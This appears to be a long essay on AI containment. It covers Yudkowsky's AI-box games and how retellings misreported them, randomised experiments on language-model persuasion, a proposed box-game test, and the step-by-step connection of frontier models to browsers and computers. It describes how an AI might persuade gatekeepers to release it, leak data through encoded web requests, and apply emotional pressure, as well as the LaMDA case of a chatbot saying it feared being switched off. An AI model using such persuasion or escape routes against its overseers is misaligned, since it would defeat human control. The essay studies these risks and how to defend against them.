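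Imperfect containment may still be well worth having. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has dangerous goals, and a 30% chance that such an AI would escape its box. The box would then cut the chance of a dangerous AI at large from 10% to 3%. Isolating a computer is also cheap, and a laboratory can do it while still working on the AI's goals. Under the repeated-exposure argument, the 30% may grow with use. That is a good reason to limit how often people consult the AI, and to wipe its memory between sessions so that it can't learn from failed attempts, rather than abandon containment.

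Staff also learn from a failed escape. If they catch an AI trying to manipulate its gatekeeper, they learn something important about its goals while it is still contained. Without a box, they might discover this too late.

The case for containment is strongest for systems only modestly above human ability. An AI slightly more persuasive than any human would still have to win over several trained people who know what it may be trying to do. They can take a week to think, consult experts, check its claims and limit its answers. These safeguards would help less against a mind that can predict their reactions in detail. Later researchers have concentrated on the less capable systems, and study how people can get useful work from a model they don't trust.

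Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AI will remain dangerous but containable. If that period lasts years, developers can use confined systems to study the problem of goals and prepare for more capable successors, but if it lasts a few days, confinement gives them only those days to do so.

Containment can also do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose developers trust their box enough to run an AI they would otherwise have left switched off, and this AI has a 40% chance of having dangerous goals. If it has the same 30% chance of getting out, there is a 12% chance that a dangerous AI escapes, which is a greater risk than running the first AI with no box. Developers could avoid this by running only systems they would be willing to run unconfined, and still confining them. But Yudkowsky's opponents liked the box because it would let developers run an AI of unknown character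 to find out what it was like, and this rule would forbid that.

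## How the games became a standard lesson

Yudkowsky offered the games as an answer to people who said nothing could persuade them to release an AI. Later writers often used the games to support the much broader claim that boxes don't work, and several mentioned only the games he won.

Yudkowsky held the broader view from the start. In the dialogue on his protocol page, the speaker who stands in for him says that security on the box makes no difference because "humans are not secure". But the bet tested only a particular gatekeeper's belief about himself, and many retellings treat the two claims as one.

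### On the blogs

*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong, and many commenters there tried to work out how he had won. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky asked for volunteers to play the AI, because plenty of people wanted to be gatekeepers but hardly anyone wanted to be the AI. He said he would no longer play himself unless Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to try it for a million dollars.

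Halfway through the essay, one reader decided to offer Yudkowsky odds of 20 to 1, staking $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100. He had known only about the successes, and learning of the two losses made him even more doubtful that Yudkowsky could persuade him. But he accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion about superintelligence and thought a real transhuman AI very probably could persuade him.

Three years later the games came up on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. In *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) knew of two games, both of which had ended in a release. Another member, DanielLC, was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky's record wasn't perfect. When Arepo asked for details, DanielLC could only point to RationalWiki, which mentioned two wins for the gatekeepers, and said he had never found complete information.

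The two also disagreed about the purpose of the games. DanielLC thought they were meant to show that boxing doesn't work, because if a human can occasionally convince someone to release them, a superintelligence would do it consistently. Arepo replied that this didn't follow, and that Yudkowsky was only trying to persuade people that a release was more likely than they thought. Arepo's reading was closer to the terms of the bet. DanielLC may still be right about superintelligence, but his argument also has to assume that a better persuader would succeed with the people who refused.

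RationalWiki is generally unfriendly to Yudkowsky, and its page *AI-box experiment* includes a joke that not even a straitjacket and a shark tank could keep him in an AI box. Yet DanielLC cited that page for the losses instead of Yudkowsky's own 2008 essay, which had reported them and which he linked later in the same thread.

### Two games and two wins

*The Singularity* (April 2014), an article in the Canadian student newspaper The Manitoban, gives a fairly careful account of the rules. It reports that Yudkowsky "convinced the gatekeeper to let him out of the box in both cases". That is true of the games against Russell and McFadzean, but by then he had played five games and lost two. The article also quotes his remark that he "just did it the hard way", which comes from an essay that also mentions the losses.

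The Manitoban called the experiment "hardly scientific" but drew two lessons from it. The first, that nobody should assume a determined gatekeeper would hold out against an AI, is a fair reading of the results. The second was that any AI must have internalised human values before it begins to improve itself, because afterwards it will be too late. Two conversations between people can't support that without much more argument about what AIs will be like and how quickly they will improve.

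The omission of the later games is probably innocent, since Yudkowsky never added them to his own page. One version of the AI Alignment Forum's page on boxing says that he "won his first two games playing as the AI", which is accurate but easy to mistake for a perfect record. Another version, *AI Boxing (Containment)*, says that he didn't always get out.

Leaving out the losses raises the upper end of the estimated release rate but barely changes the lower end. At the usual 95% level, two releases in two games are consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 100%, compared with 15% to 95% for the full record. Someone who has heard only of the wins is therefore misled less about whether a person can be persuaded to release the AI than about whether a person can refuse, since two wins in two games don't rule out a release every time.

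Even retellers who knew about the losses could get them wrong. According to the blog post *AI in a Box Experiment*, the gatekeepers kept the box locked in about 60% of the games, but in Yudkowsky's series they opened it in 60%.

The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, published in September 2025, says that "at least two" gatekeepers let the AI out, which is correct but again omits the refusals. It also says that the AI had only two hours to win its freedom. Two hours was actually the minimum time the gatekeeper had to stay, and McFadzean's game lasted twice as long. The mistake makes the wins sound more impressive because it presents a rule that helped the AI player as a limit on him.

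Academic papers have their own versions of the story. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), reports that Yudkowsky was "often able" to get out "using only persuasive arguments". "Often" overstates the result of three games, and only the players know what methods he used. The survey also presents the games as a test of the worry that an AI might exploit vulnerabilities in its confinement to communicate with the outside world. That sounds like a technical breach, which the games did not test.

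*The AGI Containment Problem* also mentions the releases and other people's later wins but leaves out the losses. However, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy draw the much more modest conclusion that people shouldn't hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI once it is intelligent enough. They treat the games as a reason to design the box differently, which seems to me a better use of them than giving up on boxes.

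The claim that boxes fail also grew stronger in papers that never mentioned the games. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) considered what to do with an AI that arrives in a radio message from another civilisation. They imagined running it on a computer on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it, and still expected it to get out. "Current research", they wrote, indicates that "even well-designed boxes are useless". One of the two works they cited for this, *Thinking inside the box*, recommends always isolating an oracle physically and warns only that isolation isn't enough.

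### A comic and a film

Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *AI-Box Experiment* (2014) gives the shortest version of the lesson. A character explains that "a superintelligent AI can convince anyone of anything", so one that can talk can't be contained. His companion, Black Hat, says "Cool" and opens the box. The AI comes out, says it liked the box and asks to go back. Black Hat refuses until it lights up the whole panel and shouts at him.

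No game tested whether an AI could convince anyone of anything. The joke depends on a different weakness, since Black Hat opens the box before the AI says anything. A laboratory that trains its gatekeepers to resist persuasion still has to keep out people who would open the box for fun.

The page *1450* on the fan site explain xkcd is more carefully worded than the comic and says that Yudkowsky persuaded "some" of his gatekeepers. In the discussion below, someone asked how anyone could know this without transcripts. The reply, which was almost exactly the original claim, was that the gatekeepers were opponents of his with verifiable identities, and that even one success is good evidence against people who say they can't be convinced.

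Readers of LessWrong were less pleased with the attention. The comic's hidden caption mocks Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might torture people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. A LessWrong user had proposed the idea in a post that Yudkowsky deleted. *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the forum's thread about the comic, drew more than 200 comments, a large share of them about the basilisk and his handling of it. One reader was annoyed that many people would first learn of the AI box alongside a speculative idea that the comic ridiculed. Yudkowsky's one point about boxes in the thread was that an oracle is "not a very good Oracle design" if it wants to stay inside so badly that it manipulates outside events to prevent its release.

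Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* reached cinemas a few weeks later. A Wikipedia article on AI capability control, copied by Knowledge (XXG), calls the film's building a physical "AI box". A programmer goes there to test a humanoid robot called Ava, who manipulates him into helping her escape and leaves him locked inside. Bright Lights Film Journal's *A Good Game of Chess* quotes her maker explaining that she was "a rat in a maze, and I gave her one way out".

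The film shows how much the games left out, though it isn't evidence about containment, because a screenwriter decides whether the AI escapes. Ava has a face and a body, and can make the programmer want to be with her. He also thinks he has come to assess her mind, so he never resolves to keep her in, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew from the start that their task was to refuse. Someone in a real laboratory might be able to release an AI without ever thinking of himself as its gatekeeper.

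### Whether the games ended work on boxing

One LessWrong commenter thought the games were a large part of why nobody was urging AI companies to box their systems. He recalled that people had debated boxing ten or fifteen years earlier, until Yudkowsky played twice and won both times. "After that, the community mostly stopped talking about boxing", he wrote. He warned that he was writing from memory and hadn't been closely involved for long, and he did make a common mistake about the results.

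Another commenter disputed the history. He thought people broadly agreed that a box couldn't hold an AI for long as its abilities grew, but disagreed about whether to use one in the meantime, in the hope of gaining a few months or even years. Shulman, who had let Yudkowsky out, thought the games provided only "a bit of evidence", and he and most of his contacts at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute still favoured some form of boxing. Although this wasn't a survey, those two institutes were where one would most expect the games to have ended support for boxing.

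Papers kept appearing too, including *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), however, gives the first commenter some support. It reports that earlier work had concentrated on methods so burdensome that developers would be unlikely to adopt them, and that there was no known work on which less burdensome methods were most effective. So fourteen years after the first game, researchers had written much more about boxing a superintelligence than about boxes that an ordinary laboratory might use. The games may have contributed to this, but it may equally be that few people saw any urgency in confining the AI systems of the time, which could hardly hold a conversation.

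Some later proposals tried to make persuasion useless. One, described on LessWrong by a researcher, puts the operator in a glass room surrounded by two layers of vacuum and concrete. The operator reads the AI's output on a screen in the wall and types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the AI's memory and blows everything up. The operator can leave only by ending the session, so he can't act outside on anything the AI persuades him of until the session is over. The AI is supposed to care only about its rewards during that session.

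A critic replied that trying to outsmart a superintelligent AI was "a Bad Idea" and that unknown physics might give it a way out. The designer thought people drew too many of their intuitions from Yudkowsky's games, where the AI isn't really boxed because it has a direct channel to the outside world. The games do only test boxes with such a channel, but most proposals for using an AI include one. Even in his design, the operator eventually leaves the room knowing the AI's advice.

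Others continued to argue for partial measures. One LessWrong reader granted that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape but wanted to make escape harder. He said the chess program Stockfish would beat him a hundred times in a row if it played without its queen, but he could usually win if it also gave up its rooks. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* proposes letting a confined AI interact only with tests fixed in advance, and its author offers to play gatekeeper against anybody. He found it "absurd that anyone would fail" the game, even though he had read Tuxedage's accounts and thought he could see how it might happen.

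### What people took on trust

Since nobody could read the logs of Yudkowsky's games, anyone who cited them was relying on the players' honesty. DanielLC did so explicitly when he defended the results on the grounds that Yudkowsky was "extremely lie-averse". It is ordinary to take a person's word for what happened, but people defer to him further when they also accept his view of what the result means.

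Some LessWrong members certainly deferred to Yudkowsky in general. In the thread about the comic, one reader admitted to having idealised him "to an unhealthy degree", and still trusted his judgement far above their own. Somebody told them to keep working on overcoming the hero worship. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's abilities, another member was unimpressed by a programming language he had started to design but wrote that "you have to be" impressed by the box games. This reasoning is close to circular, because if people believe the reports out of respect for Yudkowsky, and respect him partly because of the reports, their confidence can grow without any new evidence.

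But the view that a superintelligence would talk its way out didn't depend on him. Fabulich had argued for it before any game took place, and Chalmers reached it by considering that people would need to observe the AI. Yampolskiy, who dismissed the games as unscientific, wrote in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that boxing was unlikely to succeed. He quoted another paper's statement that there was a "general consensus" that confinement couldn't be maintained, which gave Chalmers as the example. Hippke and Learned made their case with a scenario in which an AI offers a guard the cure for the cancer that is killing his daughter, in return for a small favour. Readers can judge all of these arguments without trusting anyone's account of a private chat.

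Wins by other players reduced the need for trust as well. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, a member called Arenamontanus remarked that Yudkowsky was hard to beat in a discussion "even when he is wrong". He was more struck that somebody else had also got out, since this suggested that the result didn't depend on one man's gift for argument. Pinkgothic's log later let readers see most of a winning game. Readers still had to take it on trust that Yudkowsky himself had persuaded firm opponents of his view, by fair means and within a few hours.

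Sceptics thought this was far too much to take on trust. "I defy the data", one commenter wrote under the 2008 essay, adding that secrecy about experimental data has no place in science. A LessWrong member later called the games "totally unscientific" and said they proved little except that some people like to play a superintelligence and boast about it afterwards. His opponents conceded that the games proved little, but replied that almost everyone would have expected Yudkowsky to lose the bet, so his win had to count as some evidence.

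The reply rests on a rule of probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a skilled person can talk committed gatekeepers round, and only a 5% chance that he will hear of a release in the next game. If news of a refusal would lower his 10% to 6%, news of a release must raise it to 86%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at the 10% he started with:

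0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 86% = 10%

A sceptic can accept the rule and still change his mind much less. If he suspects that players might fake a release, he will have expected to hear of one more often, say 20% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the news raises his estimate only from 10% to 26%. The sceptics were therefore wrong to treat the games as no evidence, but they had a reasonable case for giving them less weight than Yudkowsky's admirers did.

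One LessWrong member heard about the games before Yudkowsky played them and predicted with high confidence that nobody would let Yudkowsky out. He later admitted he was wrong, but still wondered whether the gatekeepers had given in to publicise AI risk. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had denied any such trickery but "would say that in either case".

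## Experiments on persuasion by language models

Since 2025, several research groups have run randomised experiments in which language models try to persuade hundreds or thousands of people. Unlike the box games, these experiments do not require readers to trust a secret log. Many also include a control group that has no such conversation, which none of the box games had, so researchers can estimate how many people would have changed their minds anyway. The models can clearly persuade people, but it is much less clear what this implies for a gatekeeper, who knows what the AI wants and has decided to refuse.

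*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models matched or beat human persuaders in some early studies and lost to them in others, and that differences in context explain much of the variation. In many early experiments, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard, and the people they were persuading had little reason to care about the answer.

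### A quiz with money on both sides

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for accuracy. Some people worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid human partners a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

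People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did, so the drop was about twice as large with Claude. When arguing for the right answer, Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% and humans raised it to 78.0%.

Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, prematurely announced this result in his newsletter, *Import AI 414*, with the words "Superpersuasion is here". People still answered correctly more often than not when Claude was trying to mislead them, and its lead over human persuaders did not fully carry over to another model. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, people chose the answer it argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for human persuaders, a difference not statistically significant. DeepSeek did beat the humans when arguing for wrong answers. But the human figures came from the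 first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had seen through one such attempt, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

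These quiz takers became harder to persuade once they had caught the model misleading them. The simple calculation of the risk from a hundred conversations leaves this out, because it gives each conversation the same chance of success. An AI that gave only good advice until it asked for its release would not make people harder to persuade in this way.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments, run with the UK government's AI Security Institute, involved 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted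 with a model about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Other persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The models beat every group:

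| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models thus produced an average shift of about 13 points. A shift of that size doesn't always change which side someone is on, because a person who moves from 0 to 13 is still firmly opposed. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who had opposed the proposal under discussion supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

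For the coaching, the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the model to roughly human length and speed had a much larger effect than the coaching and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters.

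The result supports proposals to limit a boxed AI's output, such as Yampolskiy's suggestion that it answer only yes or no. But limiting it to human speed is not enough, because the slowed model was still about as persuasive as an elite debater, and several people have won the box game at ordinary typing speed.

### Facts and personal details

The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed ones made about 12. Among the groups of human and machine persuaders, those that made more claims tended to persuade more. Whether the claims were true had little effect on persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

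In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 language models in experiments with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. The researchers expected smaller gains from making models bigger or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

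The general argument against boxes depends on the assumption that a more capable AI would be more likely to persuade its gatekeeper. These results suggest that a model's size alone has little effect on its persuasiveness, and that the developer's choices about training matter more. However, none of the 19 models was close to superintelligence, so the results don't show whether persuasiveness levels off at some point.

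People who have played the box game often say it helps a lot to know the gatekeeper, but the experimental evidence is mixed. As Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Wardens*, a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and others found that GPT-4 persuaded people better on political topics when it had their demographic details. Another study found no such benefit for single political messages, and Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving a model people's personality scores. But demographic details and personality scores describe a person in much less detail than some box-game players could draw on. Tuxedage studied SoundLogic's ethical views before their game, and datawitch lost to a housemate.

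### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper has to act to release an AI, and changing his opinion may not be enough to make him do so. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion could change what people did, by giving each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers took part, all from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away their own money, but few people would find donating a pound to a children's charity a difficult decision.

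Signing a petition is an even smaller commitment, but it attaches a person's name to a decision. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant giving a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

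The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals and getting people to agree to small steps first, and raised signing by 23.7 points.

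The researchers also found that the models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mostly among people who already had. A committed gatekeeper opposes what the AI is asking him to do, and these models were worst at getting opponents to act. A gatekeeper who already feels it is wrong to imprison a thinking being might be more like the petition's supporters, and so might be easier to persuade.

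In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report less consistent effects on behaviour. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a policy, an investment or a health supplement, either by discussing it with Gemini 3 Pro or by reading cards that favoured one side. They could then give up part of a bonus of at most about three dollars to act on their view.

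Talking to the model made people more likely to put money into the investment than reading the cards did. It had no significant effect on whether they donated to a campaign group or paid for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed the money was real when they made their choices, because the researchers told them only afterwards that the campaign groups and products were invented.

In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the policy studies, this raised the share of replies containing tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the model was not significantly more successful. This is slight evidence against the theory that AI players win the box game through emotional pressure. However, a short chat about public policy gives an AI much less opportunity to apply such pressure than a long game in which the gatekeeper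 can feel guilty about keeping the AI confined.

### When people know what the AI wants

A gatekeeper knows from the start that the AI will argue for its release, but most people in these experiments had no warning that anyone would try to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much difference a warning makes. In July 2026, the researchers had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade.

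People who received no information about the chatbot shifted by 12.6 points out of 100. Those who saw a prominent label saying that the conversation was AI-generated shifted by about the same amount, 13.1 points, probably because nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a machine. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. They shifted by only 6.3 points and reported arguing back more in their minds, though they spent slightly longer in the conversation.

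*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result from a short warning that models may have motives beyond giving accurate information. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the average change of opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable further protection. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and in the second experiment alone, the effect of the general warning just missed statistical significance.

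So roughly half of the effect remains when people know the chatbot's purpose. But neither team asked people to resist or gave them any reason to. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy may still find its arguments good, whereas the gatekeeper has promised to refuse however good the arguments are.

A second opinion may also help. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people's decisions matched the hidden aim of a model 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% of the time when another model privately advised the person. One of the decisions was whether to grant access to files. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that later corrections could undo the effect of a model that had argued for a conspiracy theory. Both results favour giving a gatekeeper an independent colleague, provided that the colleague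 can advise the gatekeeper before the AI is released.

Persuasion also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another pound, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. This gives some support to making a gatekeeper wait, but a laboratory would probably impose a delay of days rather than months, and the follow-up doesn't show how much persuasion would remain after a week.

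### How close the experiments come to the game

These experiments differ from the original bet in what people knew about the persuader, what it cost them to give in, and whether they had already decided to refuse. This table compares four of them with Yudkowsky's first two games:

| Experiment | What people knew about the persuader | Cost of giving in | Had they committed to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
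| Liu and colleagues, quiz | It might be an AI and might not be helpful | A lower chance of an accuracy bonus, if the advice was wrong | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Not whether it was a person or an AI | Up to £1 | No |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, instructions shown | Its aim, method and instructions | None | No |
| Orchinik and Rand, specific warning | Which side it would argue for | None | No |
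| First two box games | It wanted to be released | $10 or $20, and some pride | Yes, by Yudkowsky's account |

The quiz is closest to the AI-box game in its incentives, because people lost something if an adversary misled them. But the persuader's task was much easier than in the game, because a quiz taker who doesn't know the answer has a good reason to listen. The experiment that showed people the chatbot's instructions came closest to giving them what a gatekeeper knows. No one in any of these experiments had said beforehand that nothing could change their mind.

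Other differences probably mean that a model could be more persuasive in the game than in the experiments. The conversations were short, typically ten or fifteen minutes in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, while the gatekeeper has to stay for two hours. The models mostly argued about subjects on which people already had views, and couldn't invent the facts of a story as an AI player can. They also had no reason to plead for themselves. An average shift of six points among people who had seen the instructions therefore doesn't give even a rough estimate of the release rate.

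The obvious next step is to have a language model play the box game. A brief search found no game with a model as AI player or gatekeeper that had named authors and a stated method, though one may well exist. Using models in both roles would be cheap, but a poor substitute for using a human gatekeeper. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because simulated participants behaved differently in conversation.

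### A direct test

A direct test would need gatekeepers as sure of themselves as Russell and McFadzean were. Before playing, each would give an interview of the kind Finney proposed. The researchers would tell everyone that the AI will try to get out, and would pay each gatekeeper, say, £200 for keeping it in. They could vary the sum, since people disagree about whether outside stakes make the game more realistic.

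The researchers would then randomly assign each gatekeeper to one of three groups. The first would face a model instructed to win its release, and the second a skilled human in the same role. The third would talk to a model about something harmless for the same length of time and then have the same opportunity to release it. Some people might open the box out of curiosity or mischief, and without the third group the researchers could wrongly attribute those releases to persuasion. The researchers could also promise to publish only the combined results, to discourage people from letting the AI out for publicity.

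As in 2002, a release would count only if the gatekeeper knew he was letting the AI out, so the software should ask him to confirm this in plain words. Somebody outside the research team should read the logs and interview everyone who gave in. Half of the gatekeepers in each group might also have to wait a day and talk to a colleague before their decision took effect, which would finally test two precautions people have recommended since the first games.

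A model could play far more games than any human AI player. If it played 300 and never got out, that would be good evidence that it wins less than about 1% of the time against such people, because a true rate of 1% would produce no releases at all in only about 5% of such series:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If several participants released the model, that would refute the belief that a determined person can always say no, provided that the control group released it less often and the interviews ruled out other motives. Repeating the test with successive models would show whether more capable ones are released more often. But if current models failed, Yudkowsky's claim about a transhuman mind would remain open.

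Getting ethics approval might be the hardest part. Some gatekeepers found the game distressing, so an ethics committee would probably insist that participants could stop at any time, which would remove the rule that keeps the gatekeeper in the conversation. The researchers could let anyone who stopped early keep the money and count stopping as a refusal to release the AI, since a real gatekeeper could also refuse by ending the conversation.

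Most of the logs might well remain secret too. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest under the AI Security Institute's rules. Their transcripts often contain personal information, and anyone with both the transcripts and the results could train a more persuasive model. Records of a model persuading hundreds of determined gatekeepers to release it would be much more useful for that purpose, so there would be a better reason to keep them secret than Yudkowsky had in 2002.

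## Frontier models released with internet access and tools

By the time language models could have played the box game well, the most capable ones already had web browsers. The 2002 debate was about a single sealed AI and one reluctant gatekeeper. Without any model having to argue for it, developers let the public exchange text with their models in late 2022, connected the models to the internet a few months later, and then let them operate computers.

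"Release" also means something different for companies than in the games, where the gatekeeper lets the AI go. A company that releases a model usually sells access to it, while the model keeps running on computers that the company owns or rents and can switch off. But the model's answers and actions, which a box would restrict, still reach the outside world.

### What developers connected

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It said it wanted users' feedback and called the release the latest step in its "iterative deployment", a policy of applying the lessons of each release to the next. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, the chatbot refused questions about current topics on the grounds that it had no internet access. It was therefore fairly close to the sealed computer of the early debate, except that anyone with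 an account could use it.

Hardly anybody seems to have treated the launch of ChatGPT as letting an AI out of containment. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted an account in which many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

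Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published on 23 March, announced a web browser, a tool for running programs, and connections to twelve outside services, including Expedia, Slack and the grocery company Instacart. OpenAI said users had been asking for such tools since the launch. A model that knew only its training data was often out of date, and the company also wanted to study the risks of tools in real use. ChatGPT also had a competitor in Microsoft's new Bing, which already combined web search with an OpenAI model. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the change put ChatGPT on a par with Bing.

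OpenAI gave another reason that bears directly on the old argument. It wrote that a language model by itself can only produce text, and something else has to carry out any instructions the text contains. In Vinge's story, the prisoner's slow-thinking masters carry out his instructions when they follow his advice. Plugins could do this instead of people, at the user's request.

OpenAI kept some limits. The browser could only send GET requests, which ask a website for a page, so it could not submit a form. The company said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. A GET request can still carry information out, because the sender can encode it in the address, much as Lampson's program could encode information in a customer's bill. Programs the model wrote ran in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI admitted this made the tool less useful but considered it "the right initial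 tradeoff".

Models began to operate whole computers in October 2024, when Anthropic let developers connect Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a desktop. The model looked at screenshots, moved the cursor and typed. Anthropic said that much modern work happens on computers and that it was releasing the feature early to get feedback. It also argued that, because later models might pose catastrophic risks, it was safer to find the problems with computer use while models were still fairly weak.

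OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own web browser to do things like order groceries. One of its main uses was filling in forms. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had stopped its first browser from submitting them. OpenAI again said it wanted to learn from users, and started with US subscribers to its most expensive plan. Operator asked users to confirm important actions and to enter passwords and payment details themselves. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's abilities with research tools and a virtual computer.

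These confirmations make every user a kind of gatekeeper, but only for one purchase or email at a time. The user has no training for the job and wants the agent to finish the task.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week and a reader spent one minute checking it, OpenAI would need about 330,000 readers working forty hours a week. Monitoring on that scale has to be mostly automatic. By November 2026 OpenAI was selling its most capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary subscribers and to developers building it into their own products. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that developers paid 20% less for it than for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

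### An engineer moved by a chatbot

The closest public case to a gatekeeper giving in happened at Google in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, was testing whether an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA would use discriminatory or hateful language. After many conversations he became convinced that it was sentient. He took his evidence to managers, who reviewed it and disagreed. In June he published an edited conversation in which LaMDA called itself a person and said it was afraid of being turned off. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

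Tarwedge released pinkgothic's AI after it made him feel that he was mistreating it. Lemoine felt similar sympathy, but for a real system instead of a role-played one, and he acted on it. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to talk to it. Fabulich had imagined a confined AI pleading with the public for its freedom, whereas here an employee pleaded on the AI's behalf. Lemoine lost his job, a much greater loss than any gatekeeper had risked in a game.

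The likeness ends there, because nobody has shown that LaMDA was trying to persuade him of anything. The Decoder attributed his belief to the chatbot going along with his suggestive questions. For example, he told LaMDA he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. Agreeing is the easiest way to continue such a conversation, so it is poor evidence that a chatbot is sentient.

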